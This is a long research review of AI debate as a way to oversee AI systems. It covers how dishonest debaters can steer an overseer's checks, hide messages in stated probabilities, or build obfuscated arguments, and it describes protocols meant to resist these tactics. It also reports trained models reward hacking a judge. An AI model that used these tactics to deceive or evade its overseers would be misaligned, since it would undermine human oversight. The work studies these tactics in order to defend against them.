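Stronger models can do much better when they state their confidence in words. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 difficult multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence scores 0.19, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access,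 who scored 0.105.

Good calibration on quiz questions may not carry over to harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its estimates for the 87 that turned out to be suitable averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it resolved only nine (10%). Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. It resolved four of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. The model was predicting its own success rather than judging a dispute, but an overseer that estimates how likely a check is to find an error faces a similar task. It might reasonably use such estimates to decide what to check first, but not when to stop checking.

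A different problem with human overseers is that they can start with false beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people so that about half held a mistaken view of the topic. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, which is still not much better than guessing. Hearing from a single adviser brought no improvement. People who were highly confident after the debate were right more often, so their confidence carried some information. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

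An overseer can correct its confidence by comparing past verdicts with verified answers, but the correction may not work on new kinds of dispute. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with 13 AI judges, mostly small ones, on eight kinds of task. Corrections fitted on one task and applied to another had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for a simpler correction fitted on 16 verified answers from the new task. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without verified answers or further assumptions.

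The simpler correction, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a constant. At even prior odds, this is the same as raising the likelihoods to the power α, but the overseer sets the constant from evidence instead of guessing it. In the patch example, an α of about 0.18 would turn the false 90% into the correct 60%. The overseer should fit α separately for each kind of check, because the same value would reduce the code reading's correct 70% to 54%. Checking even 16 test runs against the truth would help. If the overseer trusted the tests only when at least 13 of those runs had pointed to the right model, it would distinguish 90% reliability from 60% about 93% of the time.

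## How debaters can steer the checks

An overseer can correct its own mistakes about a check by comparing past results with verified answers. But a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to create new mistakes. It can make an uninformative check look decisive, offer claims that are true but irrelevant, make claims too vague to test, or lead the overseer to questions that the oracle gets wrong. A debater can do all of this without leaving anything out of its report, so the report-independent floor, which discourages omissions, won't prevent it.

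### Making an uninformative check look decisive

In the patch dispute, the background claim about who rewrote the module has no bearing on which model is right, so checking it has no true information gain or value. Suppose model B convinces the overseer that this check would identify the right model 95% of the time. The overseer would then calculate an expected information gain of 0.71 bits for it, above the test run's 0.53. Choosing by value of information doesn't prevent the error. With even odds and a loss of 20 for either mistake, the overseer would value the background check at 9 units and the test run at 8, and the background check also costs less.

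B can make sure the result seems to confirm its position by looking up the module's history before telling the overseer what that history would mean. If another team rewrote the module, B says that rewrites introduce bugs, and if nobody did, B says that neglected modules accumulate them. Either way, the overseer becomes 95% confident that the patch has a bug. Even if the overseer then ran the tests and the result favoured A, the odds for B would only fall from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so the overseer would still side with B.

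A debater can also talk the overseer out of a useful check. If A predicts that its patch would fail the tests, it can argue that the tests barely cover the changed code. An overseer that lowers its estimate of the tests' reliability from 90% to 55% will calculate that running them would yield less than 0.01 bits of information, and will read the code instead.

Reassurance may work especially well on AI overseers. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had eleven model configurations look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, with notes that supposedly came from a program analyser. False notes saying that a missing safeguard was present lowered the share of real vulnerabilities the models detected by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes saying that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models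 tended to look for the safeguard and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. One model's accuracy under false reassurance rose by 12 points when it verified each note in a separate call and was then shown the notes that failed. A second model gained half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant.

Style alone can change how much weight human overseers give a piece of evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, a model rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to exploit people's tendency to anchor on early information. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average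 (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no technique had a significant effect by itself. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have less effect, but training a debater also selects for whatever sways its judge.

The overseer can protect itself by writing down what each result would mean before it runs the check, using probabilities taken from records instead of from the debaters. For the background claim, it would look up in those records whether past patches to recently rewritten modules had more bugs than other patches.

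### True but irrelevant claims

A debater can also win credit for claims that pass a check but don't support its answer. Suppose the overseer assumes that a debater on the right side always tells the truth and one on the wrong side does so only half the time. Each confirmed claim then doubles the odds in the debater's favour, so three confirmations raise even odds to 8 to 1. But if the debater knows checks are coming and offers only true claims, its claims are equally likely to be confirmed whichever side is right, and the odds should not change.

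A small 2026 experiment with Llama models suggests that mistakes of this kind can make running a few checks worse than running none. The experimenter used Claude to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, both with access to the description, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge couldn't see the description and could only ask an oracle, another copy of the model, whether the text supported a particular assertion. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

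| Checks allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had got right without checks and wrong with them. In about 80% of the smaller judge's reversals, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer. In about 60% of the larger judge's reversals, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed".

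The larger judge's increase, from 6 lost debates to about 30, is too big for chance to explain. The smaller judge's increase is less certain, especially with only one check. With twenty checks, the larger judge lost none of 39 debates, but this is weak evidence that more checks solve the problem. Even if it still lost 5.3% of the time, as it did with five checks, it would lose none of 39 debates about one time in eight.

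The models date from 2024, and a better oracle would have prevented many of the errors. The larger judge was also right 98% of the time without any checks, so checks could do little except lower its accuracy. But nobody had told the dishonest debaters to exploit the checks. The judges' errors were mostly their own, and a debater trained against the checking rule might do much more harm.

True information caused a similar problem in a preliminary test by Liu and Gao. A DeepSeek model audited 30 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable version and its repaired version, and judged 10 pairs correctly. When the researchers gave it accurate facts from the analyser as a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it called more functions safe once it had finished the list. The sample is very small, but a debater could easily supply such a list.

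Barnes and colleagues saw human debaters do this on a larger scale. A dishonest debater would break a physics problem down wrongly, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. The honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack the framework, so Barnes and colleagues changed the rules so that both debaters presented their own argument.

Several relevant claims can also provide less evidence together than they seem to. If five papers all rely on the same flawed dataset, confirming all five papers' claims provides little more evidence than confirming one paper's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail on some research questions because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

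### Choosing among true claims

Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. An honest opponent has no false claim to challenge, and checks would confirm everything the debater said.

They also calculate how much a debater can convey by adjusting the probabilities it states in the 2023 protocol. To send a hidden yes-or-no message, A adds a small amount Δ to each probability for "yes" or subtracts it for "no". If Δ is less than 1/(16d), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it would have been. Here d is 150 times a measure of how strongly small changes in the steps can affect the final answer. The information that the debate conveys about the message grows at least in proportion to

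Δ² × the number of steps,

until the overseer could work out the whole message.

This channel can be very slow. If d is 150, Δ has to stay below about 0.04 percentage points, and conveying most of a one-bit message would take millions of steps. Choosing between valid answers can reveal much more. In another of their examples, a program searches at random for any marked item in a list. One half of the list contains three quarters of the marked items, and which half should stay hidden. Any marked item is a correct answer, but the program returns one from the fuller half 75% of the time, so a single answer reveals 0.19 bits.

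Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting B also challenge a drift in A's probabilities over the last W steps. A window of 256 steps is long enough to catch the largest bias that was previously safe for A. Under the new rule, a debater whose bias is big enough for the window to detect wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Catching a bias half as large takes a window four times as long, which is more work for the overseer to audit. The fix applies only to biased numbers, so it wouldn't stop a debater from picking the photographs that make the bridge's maintenance look worst.

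### Claims too vague to test

A check can't settle a claim if a debater can change the claim's meaning afterwards. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. An overseer that checks the displacement of the ice will therefore confirm the claim without learning whether the water spills over.

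The overseer can't simply rule against whichever debater is vague. Barnes and colleagues limited arguments to 250 characters, and at that length honest debaters are vague too. If a debater evades a question about a claim, cross-examination at least lets the opponent show the judge that reply whenever the debater tries to rely on the claim. The researchers were hopeful about cross-examination but thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

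Debaters can more easily steer the checks in protocols without cross-examination. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a developer might one day argue that debate training had made a system honest. They point out that a debater could define a term differently in different parts of an argument, and that judges who see only the final disputed claim might not notice. The newer protocol they base their sketch on does not prevent this.

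Before running a check to resolve a dispute, the overseer could require each debater to say which result would count against it. If debater A says the patch is "safe in normal use", it would have to name an input on which a crash would prove it wrong. If a debater can't name any such result, checking can't support its claim either.

### Questions that the oracle gets wrong

Repeated checks can deal with an oracle's random errors, and Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also expect these errors to average out over training. They are concerned about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions, and they expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their plan. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on many alignment research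 tasks.

High average accuracy gives little protection when a debater can choose the question. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions about code correctly. If a debater can steer a dispute to any of 1,000 such questions, it can choose one of the ten that people get wrong. Based on the 99% average, the overseer would credit the answer with 0.92 bits of information, but the answer would be wrong every time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, also from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the general point that trained debaters may bring people a very different mix of questions from the ones they normally answer, in which case accuracy on normal questions is a poor guide to accuracy in debates.

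The institute's post proposes letting the sceptical debater overrule the human oracle a limited number of times:

1. A argues that a claim is true, and B tries to refute it.
2. Before the debate, B commits to a way of picking out questions that it thinks people get wrong.
3. The overseer samples ordinary questions to confirm that B's method picks out no more than an agreed share, ε.
4. When the debate reaches one of the questions B picked out, B may replace the human answer with its own.

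With unlimited computing power on both sides, A can win exactly when it has an argument that would still hold despite errors on any share ε of questions. B's list would be too long to write down, so the overseer keeps a frozen copy of B and asks it about each question as it comes up. The copy would have to work out a lot in advance, and the post leaves open how to make that practical.

A reader objected that the questions bearing on any one dispute are usually a tiny share of all questions. Suppose the dispute is about whether a patch is safe, and B may overrule 1% of 1,000 questions, or ten. If only three bear on this patch, B can overrule all three and defeat a safe patch. The reply was that researchers could raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it a little. That would set ε by what keeps the method useful rather than by how often people are wrong. The method still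 makes it harder to win with a false claim, but it risks rejecting many true ones.

### How much an able opponent helps

An able opponent can expose many of these tactics. When B says that the module's history will resolve the dispute, A can point out that the history would be the same if the patch were safe. The overseer could make this routine by asking both debaters to predict the result of each check. If both predict that the history will show another team rewrote the module, the overseer has no reason to run the check.

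Barnes and colleagues use a similar rule. A debater can concede an objection, and the judge spends time only on objections that the debater contests. Contesting everything to waste the judge's attention would be risky, because the whole debate may then depend on a single contested point. The Llama debaters could not concede objections, so the judge could use its only check on a fact that neither side disputed.

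There is fairly good evidence that opponents help when they are skilled. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories they could see only through quotations. They were right 84% of the time after debates between people, and 74% after hearing one human adviser. Dishonest advisers deceived them 40% of the time. With the AI debaters of the time, which quoted much less of the story and often repeated themselves, judges' accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with one adviser.

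Training can teach the opponent to manipulate too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. When the model only wrote solutions, it learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. They then trained it to criticise solutions as well, which kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

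In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer, and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this, though the limit may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. Their judge couldn't run checks. A judge that could test an objection might be harder to fool, provided the critic didn't also choose the test.

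### Guarantees against every strategy

Some checks have a known minimum chance of catching a false claim, whatever the debater says. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. The organiser then picks requirements at random and compares each with the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each correctly executed check detects a violation with probability at least 1/J. The model can't lower this probability through anything it says, because it doesn't control the list or the random selection.

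Let q be the highest chance that a false claim has of passing one check. If the overseer accepts only after n passes in a row, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most

qⁿ.

If the overseer carries out a check correctly only with probability c, q becomes 1 − c(1 − q).

With 20 requirements, q is 0.95, and a schedule must pass 59 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. That is nearly three times as many checks as going through the whole list once. More checks also make the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the organiser gets 2% of checks wrong, a perfect schedule might pass all 59 only 30% of the time.

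Random checks work much better when any error shows up in many places. To check a large matrix multiplication, the overseer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong answer passes this check at most half the time, however small the error, so repeating it with five random vectors cuts the chance of accepting a wrong answer to at most about 3%.

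The overseer can still follow up suspicious remarks, as long as it decides in advance how often to make a random check. Suppose it makes random checks half the time and chooses the rest based on the conversation. Even if the chosen checks catch nothing, a wrong matrix product passes each round at most 75% of the time, so requiring 11 passes before accepting a product keeps the chance of accepting a wrong one under 5%.

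Without checks of this kind, the result depends on how well the overseer performs. In one test from the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6.1% of them. When Sonnet also knew that its verifier was a smaller model and had instructions to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, though the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are low, but they cover only two strategies. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was not trying to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones.

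### When a known rule is safe

An overseer should assume that debaters will learn its rule for choosing tests. Nobody told the Gemini critic that its judge preferred long objections, but training still rewarded it for writing them.

A simple way to test a rule for choosing checks is to find the highest chance a false claim has of passing when the debater knows the rule and can say anything. If that chance is well below 1 in every round, publishing the rule is harmless, because the overseer can repeat the check until false claims rarely survive. If some strategy guarantees that a false claim passes, debaters can exploit the rule, and more checks of the same kind won't help.

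| Rule the debaters know | How a false claim could still pass | When publishing the rule is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Run the check with the highest gain or value | The debater misrepresents what a result would mean, or prepares its work for the expected check | The probabilities come from records, and the debater can't tailor its work to the check |
| Check the step that the opponent names | The opponent misses the flaw, or the oracle misjudges it | The opponent can find flaws, and the oracle is reliable on the steps they dispute |
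| Accept any evidence above a fixed threshold | The debater has one strong piece of evidence for a weak case | Strong evidence is hard to obtain unless the claim is true |
| Draw from a list fixed in advance | The draw misses the flaw | The list covers the whole claim, and a draw has a good chance of exposing any flaw |

So a rule doesn't have to be random to be safe, as the fixed threshold in Glazer and Rubinstein's example with two scores shows.

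An overseer can safely publish the rule that it will run 50 tests from a private collection of 1,000, if the collection is good enough to catch most bugs. If it also publishes which 50, a model can write a patch that passes those tests and fails the other 950. The overseer should therefore draw the tests only after the model has submitted its patch, and replace any tests that the model could have learned from earlier disputes.

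## Flaws that neither model can locate

Cross-examination needs very few checks because B can name the step that is wrong. But B may have good reason to think A's conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake in a long argument for it. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). The argument has too many steps to check them all, a few wrong steps are enough to make it fail, and neither debater knows which ones are wrong. B can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

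Pointing out that the argument has this form doesn't help B, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the overseer sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably contains an error somewhere, and almost every step the overseer checks is correct.

### How the problem arose in debates between people

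The problem appeared in the physics debates described earlier, after the researchers had changed the rules to deal with evasive and ambiguous answers. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. The method goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong.
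3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend both of those statements in the same way.

Suppose the false answer is F and the related claim is P. The debater asserts "P" and "P implies F". If P is true, the second statement is false, and if P is false, the first statement is false. Finding the error therefore requires knowing whether P is true. Later rounds use a slightly more elaborate split, in which each false statement produces one true and one false statement, while true statements produce only true ones. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false.

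Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. Two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor, is prime. The honest debater says it isn't, relying on a test that can detect this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could tell which one was false for any X could use that ability to find the factors. This trick probably wouldn't work for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that checking the proof behind the test is much easier. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

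The honest arguments were long too. The researchers partly wrote out two of them, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, which is hard for a layperson. Barnes later said that the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so some flaws may have been easier to find than they seemed.

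### Why no way of picking single checks works

Suppose A's argument has 1,000 steps. Either all of them are right or exactly one is wrong, with equal probability. Nobody has any idea which step might be wrong, but checking a step always shows whether it is right.

Checking one step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding an error. If the check finds none, the probability that the argument is flawed falls from 50% to 49.975%. The expected information gain is about 0.0005 bits whichever step the overseer checks, so if it picks the most informative check, it has no reason to prefer one step to another.

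Choosing checks by their value of information doesn't help either. If either kind of wrong verdict means a loss of 20 units, each check lowers the expected loss by 0.01 units. Planning ahead makes no difference, because every further check lowers it by the same amount. If a unit equals 15 minutes of an engineer's time, a check is worth running only if it takes less than nine seconds. Letting B choose the step is no better than drawing one at random, because B can't locate the flaw.

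To have a 95% chance of finding an existing flaw, the overseer has to check 950 steps. Even if all 950 are correct, the argument still has a 4.8% chance of being flawed. This is like active-learning problems in which no check splits the possibilities well.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. That requires the argument to be short, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert can often be 90% sure of something but unable to write down, in a reasonable time, a case that a layperson could verify step by step.

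### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which A is the prover and B is an estimator who doesn't have to find the error.

1. A states its answer, and B states the probability that the answer is right. A gets a small reward to the extent that B agrees.
2. A splits its claim into parts that together settle it.
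3. B gives a probability for each part, which can depend on whether earlier parts are true.
4. The overseer compares these probabilities with the one B gave for the whole claim. If they don't match, A gains if it correctly predicted whether B's earlier figure was too high or too low, and loses if it predicted the wrong direction.
5. A picks the part on which it thinks B is most wrong, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that part as the new claim.
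6. When a part is simple enough, a person says whether it is true, and the overseer scores B's last probability against that answer.

B loses whatever A gains, and later rounds count for more. Suppose B gives a part a 70% probability of being true, and A challenges this as too low. A gains 0.3 if the part is true and loses 0.7 if it is false. If 70% is accurate, A's average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. A can expect to gain only if it has information that B's probabilities leave out.

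Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and both debaters know that exactly one is wrong, but not which. B assigns the conclusion a probability of zero. A splits the argument into ten parts of 100 steps, and B assigns each part a 90% chance of being sound. A splits one of those parts into ten, and B assigns each smaller part 99%. After one more split, B assigns each single step 99.9%. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so A gains nothing from the comparisons. A then claims that 99.9% is too low for some step, and a person checks that step. A gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so its average gain is zero.

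The person still finds the step right almost every time, so that check gives no more evidence about the conclusion than before. The overseer relies instead on B's opening probability, which B has a reason to keep accurate because A could gain from a mistake. In cross-examination, B would have to name a step and would lose 999 times out of 1,000. In this method, A chooses what to check, and if neither model can locate the flaw, A can't show that B's probabilities are wrong.

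The paper proves that this game has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover earns at least a fixed minimum reward on average, whatever the estimator does. This requires that the prover can answer every part correctly and that its argument is stable, a condition explained below. Soundness means that for any strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover, provided each split has only a few parts. Honesty therefore earns the prover the highest reward on average, but the result doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular dispute.

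The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction uses the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find one. The estimator, B, must also know roughly what the prover, A, knows. When a reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't, Irving replied that he and Brown-Cohen assume the two are the same model or similar ones. The guarantee fails if A is much stronger than B or has planted a bug that B can't detect.

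Letting A choose the check also gives it more control over which question reaches a person. Another reader pointed out that A could steer the debate towards claims that people misjudge. B would then lose either for disagreeing with the person or for giving inconsistent probabilities. Irving agreed that systematic human error is a big issue and said that handling it may require other protocols.

### Stable and unstable arguments

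An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't cause a large error about its conclusion. More precisely, if B's probability for every part is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the conclusion can be off by at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Without this condition, B could defeat a true argument. Suppose the conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps, and every step is right. B can assign the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 99.9%, the same probabilities it would honestly give for the flawed argument. A correctly assigns every step a probability of 100%, but it gains only 0.001 by contesting one. B is completely wrong about the conclusion and almost right about every step, so ρ is 1,000.

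The earlier claim, which holds if most papers support it, is much more stable. If 66 of 99 papers do, B has to reject at least 17 of them to deny the claim. That is an average error of at least 26% on the 66 papers, so ρ is just under 4. If only 50 papers supported the claim, losing one would overturn it, and ρ would be 50.

Li and colleagues give a general way to calculate ρ. They assign each part a weight so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight across all the parts that meets this condition is ρ. Each of the 1,000 steps must have a weight of 1, but a weight of 1/17 is enough for each of the 66 papers.

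### The error in the first version

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper with three more authors and reported an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability. The original definition limited how wrong B could be about each part given any combination of answers to the earlier parts, while the revised one limits how wrong B can be about each part overall.

The difference matters when B claims that several parts fail together. Brown-Cohen and Irving had described a stable argument as one in which 90% confidence in each part should give, say, 95% confidence in the conclusion. This can work if the parts fail independently. But B might say there is a one in five chance that about half the parts are false, without saying which half. Each part then has a 90% chance of being true, but a conclusion that depends on a majority of them has only an 80% chance. The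 original definition didn't cover such estimates, because once B supposes that one part is false, its probabilities for the others are far from the truth.

Under the revised definition, errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level of splitting, whereas the first version required them to shrink. The rewards have to grow by the same factor to compensate. If the final check is worth at most 1, an honest prover's guaranteed minimum is

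1/ρᵈ⁺¹,

where d is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096. The protocol still rewards honesty, but training may need a very large number of debates to pick up such a small difference.

The correction also weakens a remedy from the first version, which was to support each step with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Suppose each of 1,000 necessary steps has nine supporting papers. B can say that five of the papers behind one unknown step are wrong. This makes the conclusion false, but B's error on each paper is only about 0.06%. Under the revised definition, ρ is 1,800, worse than for the original chain. The vote also relies on the papers being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

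### A simpler protocol and a lower limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that doesn't require B to give probabilities. A splits its claim into parts and says which are true. If B shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, A loses. Otherwise, B draws one part at random, using the weights that determine ρ, and the debate continues with that part until a person judges the last one. B only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion, and doesn't need to know which are false.

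If A's original claim is false, each run catches it with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. When ρ is 4, 11 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching it with one level, but five levels could require about 3,100 runs for the same chance. That is still a lot for one dispute, though far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in a full tree with 99 parts per split. Unlike the earlier result, this guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

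The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them. Any method that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ answers, including those B uses to prepare. For a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, that is 900 answers, close to the 950 checks calculated earlier. Cross-examination avoids this limit only if B already knows which step is wrong.

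### Rejecting true arguments

Barnes praised the technical work in the 2025 paper but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that depends on every step. Barnes had always seen the problem as how to tell good long arguments from bad ones. An overseer can already avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw, but it then rejects good arguments too.

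Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that the protocol errs on the side of safety. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to win with a true answer, but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain from a false answer. They also think people should be wary of conclusions that depend on one uncertain judgement. Scientists who combine many studies often repeat the analysis with each study left out in turn, to see if the conclusion depends on any one of them.

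This reply is good for conclusions that rest on many studies but less satisfying for the patch dispute, where a single bug makes the patch unsafe. The paper suggests that A could provide enough tests that together they make a convincing case, even if B doubts each one. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. But some true conclusions may have no stable argument that people can judge, and nobody has measured how common they are.

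Barnes hopes instead for a protocol that can detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw. The proof behind the primality test is such an argument, because a mathematician can quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right. With such a protocol, an overseer could accept some long, fragile arguments without checking every step.

### Few experiments so far

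There is very little evidence on how often current models produce obfuscated arguments, or on whether these protocols help in practice. Buhl and colleagues say their safety case needs a solution to obfuscated arguments. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. More recent experiments weren't designed to test for it. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of at most 100 words, which leaves little room to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps. Elasky and colleagues didn't build arguments whose flaws the critic couldn't find.

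Guan and Hou (2026) ran the one direct test of prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages, with stronger models in place of the human judge. Training mostly failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the matching prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost all of them a probability near 50%.

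Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't clearly separate the two explanations, because all the models were far weaker than current ones, the debates were shallow, and the models struggled even to split a claim sensibly. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's answers directly instead of rewarding it for winning. The result shows that the protocol is hard to put into practice, but it provides little evidence about hidden flaws, which they didn't test.

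A better test would mix long arguments containing known flaws that the debaters can't easily find with correct arguments of the same length. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, has proposed a way to study the related question of how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem, while the judge sees only the debate. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. It isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence for that.
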